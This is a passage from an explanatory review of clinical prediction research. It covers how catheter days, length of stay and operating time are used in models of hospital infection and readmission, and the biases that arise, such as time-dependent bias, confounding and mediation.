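| 8,905 older patients in intensive care | 114 | 10 days or more in 75.4% | 10 days or more in 19.7% | 0.802 |
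| 380 after surgery for cervical cancer | 88 | over 28 days in 64.8% | over 28 days in 24.3% | 0.810 |

In the model for older patients, a catheter time of ten days or more predicts infection almost as well by itself (AUC 0.78) as it does combined with age, consciousness, kidney function and the number of catheterisations (AUC 0.80). The figure of 0.78 is the average of the share of infected patients who had a catheter that long and the share of uninfected patients who did not, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no predictor.

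For a rough comparison, Bartoszewicz, Krysik and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and outcomes of ICU patients with bacterial catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, modelled infection in a Polish intensive care unit using only facts available by admission, such as age, sex, obesity and COVID-19. The model had an AUC of 0.620 among 3,170 patients, 301 of whom were infected.

In the reports Zhang and colleagues reviewed, AUCs in the derivation data ranged from 0.611 to 0.993. The highest came from the spinal surgery model, whose developers chose among ten candidate variables using data with only 32 infections. Zhang and colleagues attribute this AUC to severe overfitting, meaning that the model fit chance features of those 140 patients. In another report, a stay of more than 30 days in neurological intensive care had an odds ratio of 272 for infection. The training data contained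 17 infections, and the stay covered the same period in which the researchers looked for them.

Only two reports tested a model on a separate set of patients. One of them, by Hur and colleagues in Seoul, reported an AUC of 0.970 on later patients at the same hospital. Their comparison group had no catheters and so could hardly develop a catheter infection, and their system's default rules used urine cultures, which are part of the diagnosis. Like the S-CRI, the model was trained on total catheter days but then run on the days so far. *Prediction of risk of acquiring urinary tract infection during hospital stay* describes how the hospital sorted its patients into high and low risk every day and marked the high-risk patients in red on the summary screen.

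The second external test, at a different hospital in Taiwan, gave 0.758. The model tested there is the only one Zhang and colleagues rated at low risk on predictors.

### A gap that exposure alone can produce

Zhang and colleagues criticized the use of catheter days for two reasons. First, the total isn't known when the catheter is inserted, which is enough to exclude it from a forecast made then. Second, infected patients had catheters for two to four times as long as uninfected ones, which Zhang and colleagues took as confirmation that the days had accumulated after the infection. The second argument is wrong, because the risk of infection rises the longer a catheter stays in, and this alone can produce such a gap.

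If the risk of infection is 1% on every catheter day, slightly above the rates that Ling and colleagues give, the probability of an infection within n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 6.8% for 7 days and 19.0% for 21 days. The odds ratio for 21 days against 7 days is 3.2, although the risk on day 21 is the same as on day 1.

In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 800 have a catheter for 5 days and 200 have one for 30 days. The daily risk is again 1%, and infection does not affect when the catheter comes out. About 39 of the 5-day patients and 52 of the 30-day patients become infected.

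| | 91 infected patients | 909 uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean catheter days in total | 19.3 | 9.1 |
| Mean catheter days until infection or removal | 9.7 | 9.1 |

The infected patients had catheters for twice as long because long-term patients had more days on which to catch an infection. The infections did not prolong catheter use. If each infection had added five catheter days, the infected patients' 19.3 days would have become 24.3, and an analyst with only the totals could not tell whether infection had prolonged catheter use.

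The review's finding of information leakage stands, but we can't tell from the gaps in the table how many of the catheter days came after infection. As outside evidence that catheter time is a risk factor, Zhang and colleagues cite *7295 elderly hospitalized patients with catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which reports an odds ratio of 6.35 for ten or more catheter days, from a logistic regression. Unless the count stops at infection, that figure may also mix days before infection with days after it.

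Every patient in the unit studied by Bartoszewicz and colleagues had a catheter throughout the stay, for a median of 21 days in infected patients and 8 days in the others. An earlier version of their model included catheter duration and gave an odds ratio for infection of 1.92 with each rough doubling of that duration. They withdrew the estimate because they had no dates of onset and the infection may have lengthened the stay.

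They also found that other totals grow with the length of a stay. Infected patients had far more days of treatments such as mechanical ventilation than uninfected patients, but the two groups' ventilation figures per 100 days of observation were almost equal, at 81 and 79. A rule that uses treatment totals can therefore reflect length of stay even when length of stay is not one of its variables.

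### Comparing patients on the same day

Counting only the days before infection removes any effect of the infection on catheter time, but the comparison can still mislead. In the invented ward, the gap shrinks to 9.7 against 9.1 days, which would suggest that catheter time hardly matters, even though 26% of the long-term patients become infected, compared with 5% of the short-term ones.

The comparison fails because the count of catheter days stops early for infected patients but continues until the catheter is removed for everyone else. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes the same fault, called time-window bias, in studies of drugs and cancer. The solution there is to measure exposure over equal periods in both groups.

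An analyst can compare a patient who becomes infected on day 12 with patients who still have a catheter and no infection on day 12. These patients form the risk set for that day, and the rate of new infections among them is the hazard. In the invented ward, the hazard is 1% on day 3, when nearly all 1,000 patients are at risk, and still 1% on day 25, when about 157 remain. An analyst who calculates the hazard for each day would correctly conclude that the daily risk is constant and that a patient's cumulative risk rises with each day on a catheter.

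A hazard can also be used to estimate how many infections earlier removal would prevent. If a hospital took out 1,000 catheters five days sooner, it would avoid 5,000 catheter-days. At 4.1 infections per 1,000 days, that would prevent about 20 infections, provided that those days carry an average risk and that bacteria have not already established themselves. An odds ratio for total days is not enough to calculate this number. Some catheters could be removed earlier, at least in the six Korean hospitals studied in *Current status of indwelling urinary catheter utilization and catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, where the proportion of patients with no good reason to keep the catheter rose from 8.5% on day 7 to 23.1% on day 28.

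Even if the daily risk of infection rises with time, later days may not be more dangerous in themselves. In *On the role of length of stay in healthcare-associated bloodstream infection* (2012), Jeon, Neidell and colleagues analysed 113,893 admissions to a New York hospital, counting each patient-day as a separate observation. In the raw data, the daily risk of a bloodstream infection rose during the stay. The risk was constant once they adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and whether the patient had a central line (a tube into a large vein), a ventilator or an intensive care bed on that day. Those still in hospital after several weeks were mostly sicker patients who needed invasive treatment.

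Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against blaming the hospital environment for the link between long stays and infection. Extra days still add risk, because even a constant risk accumulates. If a longer stay leads to more central lines, the adjustment also removes part of the stay's harm from the estimate.

### Time-dependent bias and multi-state models

These errors are all forms of time-dependent bias, which *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A* defines as the result of treating an exposure that changes over time as if it were known at the start. This happens with total catheter days, and with infection itself when researchers estimate how much longer infected patients stay in hospital.

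Adjusting for patients' characteristics at the start does not remove the bias, according to Beyersmann, Kneib and colleagues (2009) in *Nosocomial Infection, Length of Stay, and Time-Dependent Bias*. In *Accounting for length of hospital stay in regression models in clinical epidemiology*, Weber and Wolkewitz (2020) examined the common practice of adjusting a logistic regression for the entire stay, including the time after infection. They conclude that researchers should not use this method at all for hospital-acquired infections, and they recommend multi-state models instead.

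A multi-state model divides a patient's time into states. Every patient starts in the state "in hospital, not infected" and can move to "infected", "discharged" or "dead". An infected patient can then be discharged or die. The model estimates a separate hazard for each move. It counts days in the first state as exposure and days after infection as aftermath, so a patient who becomes infected on day 20 contributes 20 days to the uninfected group and then joins the infected group. *Estimating extra length of stay due to healthcare-associated infections* uses this approach.

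Discharge and death need their own states because they end the chance of a hospital infection. *Risk factors for the development of nosocomial pneumonia and mortality* calls them competing events. In the invented ward, catheter removal is the competing event. If every catheter stayed in for 30 days, 26% of patients would become infected. Only 9% do, because most catheters come out on day 5. An analyst who treated the 800 short-term patients as lost to follow-up would report 26%.

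Studies of how much an infection prolongs a hospital stay show the size of the correction most clearly. The naive method compares the total stays of infected and uninfected patients. In the invented ward, the same comparison of catheter days would attribute ten extra days to infections that added none. Barnett, Beyersmann and colleagues used hospital data from Argentina in *The Time-Dependent Bias and its Effect on Extra Length of Stay*. Infections appeared to add 11.23 days to a stay when the analysis ignored the timing of infection and 1.35 days when it accounted for it.

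In other studies, the two kinds of estimate differed by a smaller factor but by more days. ContagionLive's *Risk-Set Matching Cuts Bias in Estimating Effects of Hospital-Acquired Infections* covers 237,625 children's hospital stays, 374 of them with a confirmed infection. Conventional matching attributed 31 extra days to an infection, and matching within the risk set attributed 12. In Nelson's review, *The Magnitude of Time-Dependent Bias*, conventional estimates from five studies averaged 12.6 days higher than estimates that matched patients on the timing of infection.

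These figures cover several kinds of hospital infection. For catheter infections in intensive care, *Estimating individual risk of catheter-associated urinary tract infections using explainable artificial intelligence* (Sufriyana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 1.59 extra days. The raw difference in the Polish unit was 14.8 days. If the lower figure is roughly right for the Polish unit too, most of the gap in catheter time comes from exposure and from sicker patients staying longer, not from the infection.

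The better methods need the date of each infection and, as *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* points out, enough infections to support a more complex model. Bartoszewicz and colleagues had 301 infections but not their dates. Several reports in the review had too few infections even for an ordinary regression.

### A model that counts the days as they pass

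Sufriyana and colleagues built the Taiwanese model whose predictors were not criticized. They used data on 122,417 patient-days with a catheter at three hospitals and treated each day as a separate observation. Of the 14 predictors, the two that concern time are a hospital stay of at least 4 days and an intensive care stay of at least 10 days. Zhang and colleagues accepted both because they count only the days up to the day of each prediction.

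The review also lists catheter duration among this model's predictors, but Sufriyana and colleagues had dropped it. They first tried a cut-off of six days, but at least one combination of catheter time and outcome had no observations. They could not use the exact number of days either, because its missing values were related to the outcome. So the only report rated low-risk on predictors does not use catheter days.

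Daily counting makes forecasting possible, because on the fourth day staff know that the patient has been in hospital for four days. After adjustment, patients who had been in hospital for at least 4 days had 2.3 times the hazard of the others. Some of that difference may reflect which patients are still there on day 4, as with the bloodstream infections in New York, so it does not show that discharge on day 3 would prevent infections.

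Its overall PROBAST rating was still high because of how the outcome was defined. Sufriyana and colleagues counted a case if the record contained a diagnosis of urinary infection or just an order for a urine culture, as long as there was no diagnosis of pneumonia. A culture order is a care-process variable, so the model partly predicts when doctors will suspect an infection.

About 14% of all patient-days were positive under this definition, but infection rates elsewhere are below 1% per catheter-day. The broad definition probably explains part of the difference, and one infection may have marked several days as positive. A daily forecast is fair only if each patient's record ends at the first infection.

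The AUC of 0.758 at the third hospital is lower than most of those in the review, but it is a more believable estimate of how well a rule can perform with the facts available on the day. Sufriyana and colleagues had hoped to clear about 90% of the negative patient-days, but no threshold did so with an acceptable balance of benefit and harm. The threshold they chose detects 97.6% of positive days but clears only 21% of negative ones. It flags about 83% of all patient-days, and 22.9% of the flagged days are positive, compared with 19.3% of all days at that hospital. Guidelines already advise staff to reassess every catheter regularly, so an alert on five days out of six would seldom change whom they check.

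## Length of stay in rules for readmission

A readmission forecast starts when the patient leaves hospital. Staff know the full length of stay by then, and a later readmission cannot have lengthened it. The main objection to the S-CRI's day count therefore does not apply.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to predict readmissions. *LACE Index to Predict the High Risk of 30-Day Readmission*, a 2022 review, notes that a US programme penalises hospitals whose 30-day readmission rates exceed the national standard.

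### The LACE index

One of the most common readmission scores is LACE, from *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* (van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues, 2010). The researchers followed 4,812 patients who went home from medical and surgical wards at 11 hospitals in Ontario. Within 30 days, 385 of them (8.0%) died or had an unplanned readmission. Four of the 48 candidate variables stayed in the model, and their initials give the index its name.

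| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Length of stay | 0 for less than a day; 1, 2 or 3 for that number of days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13 days; 7 for 14 days or more |
| Acuity | 3 for an emergency admission |
| Comorbidity (Charlson score, a weighted count of chronic illnesses) | Same as the Charlson score up to 3; 5 for a score of 4 or more |
| Emergency department visits in the previous six months | 1 per visit, up to 4 |

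The LACE score runs from 0 to 19, and the expected risk of death or unplanned readmission rises with it from 2.0% to 43.7%. Length of stay can add seven points, more than any other component. In the S-CRI every day adds the same amount, whereas in LACE the early days count most and days after the fourteenth add nothing.

The index is moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.684 in a test on one million Ontario discharges. In the original patients, it predicted death (0.793) better than unplanned readmission (0.679). *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, reports an AUC of 0.70. In that study, 16% of patients scored 10 or more, a common cut-off. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the others. The cut-off therefore identified about 41% of the unplanned readmissions,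 and four out of five flagged patients did not have one within 30 days.

*Utility of the LACE index to assess risk of mortality and readmission* (2024) evaluated the index in 164 patients with spinal infections, nearly all of whom stayed in hospital for weeks. The ten who died within 30 days of discharge had a mean score of 13.4, compared with 11.0 for the rest, but their stays were hardly longer (21 days against 20). A 20-day stay alone gives seven points, so the usual cut-off of 10 would probably flag most of these patients. Van Walraven and colleagues had warned that the index is unreliable in populations unlike the one they studied.

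The timing advantage also depends on when staff calculate the score. A hospital that wants to arrange home nursing needs the score some days before discharge, when the final length of stay is still unknown. El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues (2017) report in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* that a Toronto teaching hospital had to modify LACE to run it in real time.

### Stay in two sets of learned rules

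LACE gives every patient points for length of stay. Rule-learning algorithms can leave it out, as one did in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025). The study used 12,172 admissions to the intensive care unit in Leiden. The outcome was a return to intensive or medium care within seven days of moving to a ward, which happened to about 7% of patients. The algorithm produced five rules from 550 variables.

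| Rule | Patients | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea of the stay at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 494 | 22.3% |
| Longest clotting time of the stay at least 43.1, and mean urea at least 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Mean white cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 464 | 16.2% |
| At least 6 potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% |
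| At least 2 platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 3,922 | 1.9% |
| None of the above | 3,220 | 5.9% |

The rules have no order. If several apply to a patient, the estimated risk is the readmission rate among all patients who match at least one of those rules. The rules had an AUC of 0.705 in 2,435 test patients, compared with 0.752 for the best opaque model.

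None of the rules includes length of stay, but the first two indirectly reflect it. Patients covered by the first rule had spent a median of 9.6 days in intensive care, compared with 1.1 days for all patients. The first two rules also use the highest value recorded during the stay, so each extra day gives a patient another chance to exceed the threshold. Still, urea and breathing rate describe the patient's condition more directly than length of stay does, and a doctor can check them before discharging the patient.

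Two of the rules use test counts, which are care-process variables. Many potassium tests are associated with a high risk, probably because staff were worried about the patient. Repeated platelet tests after heart surgery are associated with a low risk, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they reflect routine monitoring of stable patients. Both counts are complete after 24 hours, so they involve no leakage, but ordering fewer potassium tests would not keep patients out of intensive care.

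The second study, *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* (Huang, Talwar and colleagues, 2022), kept length of stay. It covered 372,293 patients with pneumonia, 13.0% of whom returned to hospital within 30 days. Its method generates many candidate rules from decision trees and keeps a small weighted set. The AUC was 0.659, close to the 0.661 of the best other model.

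A stay of six days or less appears in two of the nine most important rules, and both rules lower the predicted risk. One also requires that the patient had no procedures and no complicated high blood pressure. The other also requires a low-severity illness and no code for an external cause, such as an injury. In both rules, the short stay helps describe an uncomplicated case.

Length of stay ranked third in importance, and the number of diagnosis codes ranked first. Unlike length of stay, the number of codes is usually not final at discharge.

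The choice of outcome also matters. Death at home is a competing event for readmission, so LACE counts deaths as well as readmissions. Yang and colleagues had no data on do-not-resuscitate orders, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their results, because patients with such orders would not return to intensive care.

### The same seven points for different reasons

Suppose a man with heart failure arrives as an emergency, has visited the emergency department once in the past six months, and goes home after eight days. His LACE score is 11, which means a risk of 14.4%. If he had left after three days, the score would be 9 and the risk 10.3%. But his heart would have been no stronger, and he would have missed five days of treatment, so the lower score does not show that earlier discharge would have protected him.

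A patient can score all seven points for a long stay because of severe illness, a complex operation or a complication. Another may have recovered a week ago and still be waiting for a place in a care home. Earlier discharge would not change any of these reasons, and it could send the patient who is waiting for a care home back to a home where nobody can help.

The original LACE data suggest that length of stay stands in for events such as complications in hospital. Complications were more common among patients who later died or were readmitted (19.0%) than among the others (12.2%). They did not qualify for the final model, probably in part because length of stay already carried much of the same information. Leaving them out makes the index simpler and does not hurt its forecasts, but it also hides the part of the risk that a hospital might be able to prevent.

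Longer stays can be associated with more readmissions even when they lower every patient's risk. In a hypothetical hospital, 800 mildly ill patients leave after 3 days and 40 of them return, while 200 severely ill patients leave after 9 days and 60 return. The long-stay patients return at six times the rate. If leaving a day early raised each patient's risk by a tenth, discharging everyone a day sooner would increase readmissions from 100 to 110, and length of stay would predict readmission just as well as before.

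In real data, the link between length of stay and death does not always run in the same direction. *The Increase of Osteoporotic Hip Fractures and Associated One-Year Mortality in Poland* summarises studies of people with broken hips. In Sweden, among patients who stayed ten days or less, shorter stays were associated with more deaths after discharge. In another cohort, patients who stayed 11 to 14 days had 32% higher odds of death than those who stayed up to five days.

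*Organizational Factors and Long-Term Mortality after Hip Fracture Surgery* found higher mortality after hospital stays shorter than 10 days or longer than 20. It suggests that long stays may indicate complications and that some short ones may be premature discharges. This is plausible, but a regression on the number of days cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require data on stays that were shortened for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

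### When whole hospital systems shorten stays

Length of stay can change because of a shift in policy or habit that affects all patients. Bartel, Chan and Kim (2019), in *Should Hospitals Keep Their Patients Longer?*, cite two American examples. Stays in veterans' hospitals became shorter between 1997 and 2010 without a rise in mortality. Among Medicare patients with heart failure, stays became shorter between 1993 and 2006, while death rates stayed level or rose, depending on the measure.

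In *Newborn Length of Stay and Risk of Readmission* (2017), Harron, Gilbert and colleagues studied about 4.7 million babies born in English hospitals between 2005 and 2014, excluding those who needed intensive care. After vaginal births, stays fell by 2.0% a year and readmissions rose by 4.4% a year. After caesareans, stays fell by 3.4% a year and readmissions rose by 5.1% a year.

Comparing years avoids the problem that sicker babies stay longer, as long as babies in general did not become sicker. But it also mixes the effect of shorter stays with everything else that changed over the decade, such as mothers' ages and breastfeeding rates. Harron and colleagues therefore analysed the same births in other ways. In the raw data, babies who stayed longer were readmitted more often. After adjustment for recorded risk factors, a longer stay went with fewer readmissions only for babies born vaginally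 at 34 to 36 weeks. Babies born at that stage made up about 2% of the total, so shorter stays probably explain little of the national rise.

A surgical example suggests the opposite. In *Enhanced recovery program for hip and knee replacement reduces death rate*, the mean stay fell from 8.5 to 4.8 days after a change in care, and deaths within 30 days fell from 15 in 3,000 patients to 1 in 1,500. The later patients had more high blood pressure and diabetes, so better health is not an obvious explanation. But the comparison includes only 16 deaths, and other aspects of surgery may have improved in the meantime.

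### Discharge before the weekend

An instrumental variable, which shifts the length of stay for reasons unrelated to health, can be used to compare patients treated in the same period. According to Harron and colleagues, it must affect the stay, it must not affect the outcome in any other way, and no hidden factor may influence both it and the outcome. The analyst compares outcomes between groups with different values of the instrument, then divides the difference by the difference in their average stays.

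Bartel and colleagues compared 1.3 million Medicare patients with heart attacks by day of admission. The average stay was 5.3 days, so patients admitted on Monday or Tuesday are due to leave around the weekend, and hospitals tend to send them home before it. A heart attack can happen on any day, and these patients' recorded age, illnesses and treatments were almost identical to those of patients admitted from Wednesday to Friday.

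In the ordinary regression, longer stays were associated with more deaths in the 30 days after discharge. With the instrument, an extra day instead lowered the estimated risk of death from 6.12% to 5.72%. The first result most likely reflects sicker patients staying longer, which is also why length of stay is useful in a risk score.

The second result needs some caution. Admission early in the week shortened the stay by only about 5%, roughly a quarter of a day, so the estimate of 0.4 percentage points per day rests on a mortality difference of about 0.1 percentage points. A small difference in care between weekdays could produce that, for example if surgeons have fuller schedules on Mondays. Bartel and colleagues calculated that a hidden confounder would need a much larger effect than any they had measured to explain the result, and two alternative instruments gave estimates in the same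 direction. The estimate applies only to patients whose discharge date depends on the weekend, and it does not show that a fifteenth day would help someone who has already stayed for fourteen.

The 2019 version of the study analyses mortality rather than readmission, although Columbia Business School had publicised an earlier version with the finding that one more day in hospital significantly cut readmissions. The Incidental Economist's *Do falsification tests*, a commentary on the earlier work, calls for a further check that looks for an effect where there should be none, for example in patients whose stays do not vary with the day of admission.

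Mortality and readmission don't always rise together. *Weekend discharge after hip fracture surgery is associated with increased 30-day mortality*, a Norwegian study of 35,138 fractures, found higher mortality after weekend discharges but no difference in readmissions.

For newborns, Harron and colleagues used readmission as the outcome. Their instruments were each hospital's average stay and the number of births there on the same day, since staff on a full ward may send families home sooner. These analyses also found a benefit of longer stays only for babies born vaginally at 34 to 36 weeks. Both instruments are open to doubt, because babies on a crowded ward may also get less attention.

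### Randomised trials of faster recovery

Randomised trials assign care by chance, so researchers don't need to find a natural experiment. Enhanced-recovery programmes are sets of measures taken before, during and after surgery that help patients regain their strength sooner. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery Guidelines and Hospital Length of Stay* (Sauro, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 74 randomised trials with 9,076 patients. Almost all the programmes got patients out of bed early, and most changed pain relief, diet and the use of drains and tubes.

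Patients in the programmes went home 1.88 days sooner on average than patients with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.81) and had 29% fewer complications. Their risk of readmission within 30 days was 1.04 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.35). The trials therefore found no sign that the shorter stays increased readmissions, though they cannot exclude an increase of about a third.

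Only 15 of the 74 trials had a low risk of bias, and few reported how closely staff followed the programme. The patients' average age was about 50, compared with 61 in the LACE study, and older patients with several illnesses may fare differently.

More importantly, none of these trials tested earlier discharge alone. The programmes changed the care, and patients left sooner at least partly because they recovered faster. The trials therefore do not contradict the heart-attack study, in which patients left early because the weekend was approaching. The effect of a shorter stay depends on how the hospital shortens it, so removing drains sooner can have a different effect from emptying beds on Friday, even if the average stay is the same.

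### Looking for what prolonged each stay

If the effect depends on why the stay is long, a hospital needs to know why. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for reasons in clinical notes at a public hospital in San Francisco. They chose adults who had stayed 4 to 20 days with one of five common problems, such as sepsis or stroke. For each patient, the model proposed avoidable causes of delay, with a confidence score and evidence for and against from the notes. Clinicians then rated the proposals on a five-point scale.

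Across 287 ratings for 52 patients, the model's score was within one point of the clinician's in 76.7% of cases. This is a lenient standard, since two scores picked at random would meet it 52% of the time. On 18 proposals that all six reviewers rated, the model's scores were within one point of the reviewers' about as often as the reviewers' scores were within one point of one another's (77.8% against 72.6%). Scores matched exactly only about a third of the time in both comparisons, so the clinicians often disagreed with one another about what had caused a delay.

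Vossler and colleagues then ran the system on 500 stays and grouped its proposals into 27 themes. These included all six categories from an earlier manual review, such as late discharge planning and slow specialist consultations. That review had taken about 100 hours for 25 patients. The system also identified six new themes, including late conversations about the goals of care.

The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they gave their ratings, which may have biased them towards its conclusions. They also judged only the causes the model had proposed, so the study cannot show how many causes the model missed. The team states that the method provides no causal analysis. During development, the team stopped asking which factors had lengthened the total stay, because several delays usually overlapped and the experts did not think about delays that way. In the final version, the team asked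 instead which individual steps in a patient's care were slow.

A follow-up from the same group, *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), returns to the total stay. It treats each stay as a chart of steps, in which a step can begin only when everything it depends on has finished. If T is the time at which a step is complete and W is the wait after its last prerequisite, then

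T(step) = max T(prerequisites) + W(step)

A patient can leave only when the last requirement for discharge is met, so shortening one delay may not shorten the stay. Suppose a patient's antibiotics end on day 6 and a nursing home place opens on day 9. Ending the antibiotics two days sooner saves no time. Finding the place five days sooner saves only three days, because the patient still has to finish the antibiotics.

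To estimate how many days a proposed change would save, an expert or a language model draws the chart for each patient and adjusts the steps the change would directly affect. A statistical model fitted to past patients then fills in the later steps. For eleven possible changes at a public hospital, the language model's estimates closely matched those of human experts.

None of the changes had been tried with patients yet, so agreement with experts does not prove that they would save days. The method also assumes that the charts are correct and that patients do not compete for the same scanner or social worker. The San Francisco hospital plans to introduce changes based on the first study's findings and measure their effects. The hospital will need to count deaths and readmissions as well as days, because both the heart-attack study and the surgical trials suggest that how a stay is shortened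 matters.

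## Operating time and surgical complexity in knee-replacement infection

A long operation, like a long hospital stay, may harm the patient or may only indicate a difficult case. An infection that develops days after surgery can lengthen the stay but not the operation, so the main problem here is confounding. A wound that stays open longer gives bacteria more time to enter, but surgeons also take longer on scarred or deformed joints, which may be more prone to infection however fast the surgeon works.

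### Models that rank operating time highly

Piebpien, Tansawet and colleagues (2024), in *Can machine learning models improve the prediction of surgical site infection*, used records of 12,596 abdominal operations at a Bangkok hospital to predict surgical site infection within 30 days. Infection followed 6.0% of operations longer than two hours and 1.0% of shorter ones, so the odds were about six times as high after a long operation. The odds were still four times as high in a logistic regression that adjusted for five other variables, including blood transfusion and whether the patient had several procedures at once.

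Operating time was the most important variable in all four of the group's machine-learning models. To see whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, the group calculated SHAP values, which split a prediction into contributions from individual variables. A long operation raised the predicted risk in two of the models but appeared to lower it in the other two, a decision tree and a random forest.

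Piebpien and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency but do not explain it. A real protective effect is hard to believe because the raw data clearly show the opposite. The cause may be a simple plotting error. Common SHAP software produces two sets of values for a decision tree or random forest, one for infection and one for no infection, and plotting the wrong set reverses every sign. In the random forest, blood transfusion also appeared protective, although infection followed 10.6% of operations with a transfusion and 2.3% of those without.

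Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of postoperative infectious complications in elderly patients with colorectal cancer*, based advice on a model's ranking of its variables. Of their 512 patients in Hefei, China, 125 had an infection after surgery for bowel cancer. Operating time ranked third in their best model, behind a blood measure of inflammation and diabetes. Tian and colleagues recommend planning long operations in detail so that surgeons can shorten them as much as possible without lowering quality.

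The ranking does not show that shorter operations would prevent infections. The model had no direct measure of how difficult each operation was. Its outcome also included pneumonia and urinary infections, which bacteria entering an open wound would not explain. Longer surgery might contribute to these infections through blood loss and tissue damage, as Tian and colleagues suggest, but a frail patient with a difficult tumour could have both a long operation and pneumonia without one causing the other.

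*A machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications in lung cancer* (2026) interprets its predictors more carefully. Lymph node removal was one of the two strongest, but the paper warns against a causal interpretation because this variable may partly be a proxy for the burden of disease and the complexity of the operation. The same warning would apply to the duration of surgery, another of the model's main predictors.

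Reviews of models for infected joint replacements differ on how often operating time appears as a predictor, though they cover different studies. *From data to decisions* (2026) lists it among the key predictors in machine-learning models for knees. In *Prediction Models for Periprosthetic Joint Infection*, Pourghazi, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found it in only one of six machine-learning models of infection risk and one of eleven traditional statistical models. The lower count makes sense for models that doctors would use before surgery, when the length of the operation is unknown.

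### A complexity index fixed before the analysis

Hoskins, Gusho and colleagues (November 2026) measured the difficulty of knee replacements directly in *A pre-specified surgical-complexity index is associated with a graded increase*. They studied 2,920 first-time replacements in 2,350 patients at one New Zealand institution and used the national joint registry to find later operations at other hospitals. Over a median of 7.4 years, 51 knees needed a further operation because of infection (a septic revision) and 104 for another reason, such as a loose implant (an aseptic revision).

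The complexity index gives one point for each of five markers:

- a constrained implant, which restricts the knee's movement to make up for weak ligaments
- a stem that anchors the implant in the shin bone
- a stem in the thigh bone
- an implant already present from earlier surgery
- a deformity outside the joint, or an old fracture

Hoskins and colleagues chose the markers before any analysis. Each had to be objective, knowable from the X-ray and the surgical plan, and missing from national registries. They weighted all five equally because weights fitted to 51 infections would mostly reflect chance. The S-CRI's diagnosis groups, by contrast, depended on the outcomes in the test data.

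Death is a competing event for revision, and 525 patients died. The analysis therefore used a Fine–Gray model, which keeps patients who have died in the denominator, so its hazard ratio reflects how many patients actually have a revision. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and whether the anaesthetist had graded the patient as severely ill.

Each additional marker was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.61 for septic revision (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.04) and 1.06 for aseptic revision (0.84 to 1.33).

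| Markers | Knees | Septic revisions | Infection within five years | Aseptic revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,395 | 35 | 1.5% | 86 (3.6%) |
| One | 348 | 6 | 1.5% | 8 (2.3%) |
| Two or more | 177 | 10 | 5.9% | 10 (5.6%) |

The title describes the increase as graded, but knees with one marker had the same five-year infection rate as knees with none. The ratio of 1.61 per marker averages no increase at the first marker with a steep increase at the second, and Hoskins and colleagues point to a practical threshold at two markers. If the 177 knees above that threshold had become infected as often as the others, there would have been about three septic revisions instead of ten, so the main finding depends on roughly seven extra infections.

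Sex does not explain them. Men had 2.83 times the infection hazard of women in this study, but they made up 29% of the patients with two or more markers and 54% of those with none.

### Operating time as a mediator

Complex operations took longer. The mean time was 85 minutes for knees with no markers, 111 minutes for those with three and 122 minutes for those with four. Removing old metal and fitting a stemmed implant add time, so operating time lies on the path from complexity to infection, which makes it a mediator of complexity's effect rather than a confounder.

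When operating time is a mediator, adjusting for it removes any harm that complexity does by prolonging the operation. That harm is a real part of the link between complexity and infection, whereas adjusting for a confounder removes a false part. The remainder is an estimate of complexity's direct effect, which would persist if complex operations took no longer than simple ones.

The researchers had operating times for 2,722 knees. In these, the hazard ratio per marker was 1.58 before adjustment for operating time and 1.55 after it. The share of the effect that passes through time is approximately

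(ln 1.58 − ln 1.55) / ln 1.58 ≈ 0.04

Hoskins and colleagues report 5%. The small gap probably comes from rounding or from a slightly different formula.

Surgical complexity affects both operating time and the risk of infection, so an analyst who wants to know whether long operations cause infection should adjust for it as a confounder. In the same regression, with complexity held constant, each extra minute multiplied the hazard of infection by 1.002 (0.990 to 1.015), which is equivalent to a factor of 1.06 (0.74 to 1.56) for an extra half hour. The study therefore found no sign that operating time itself affects the risk, but it could not exclude a substantial effect.

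Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce bias. Suppose some surgeons are slow and also have more infections for other reasons, such as rougher handling of tissue. Among operations of equal length, the complex ones would then more often have a fast surgeon, which would make complexity look safer than it is. Checking for this bias requires each surgeon's identity, which the study did not have.

### Larger series that link duration to infection

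Several much larger studies have found more infections after longer knee-replacement operations. Namba, Inacio and Paxton (2013), in *Risk factors associated with deep surgical site infections*, studied 56,216 knees in an American health-care system, 404 of which (0.72%) developed a deep infection. According to Hoskins and colleagues, operating time predicted infection in that study when considered alone but did not enter the final adjusted model, and Namba's team interpreted operating time as a proxy for complexity. A sub-analysis still linked each extra 15 minutes to a 9% higher risk of infection.

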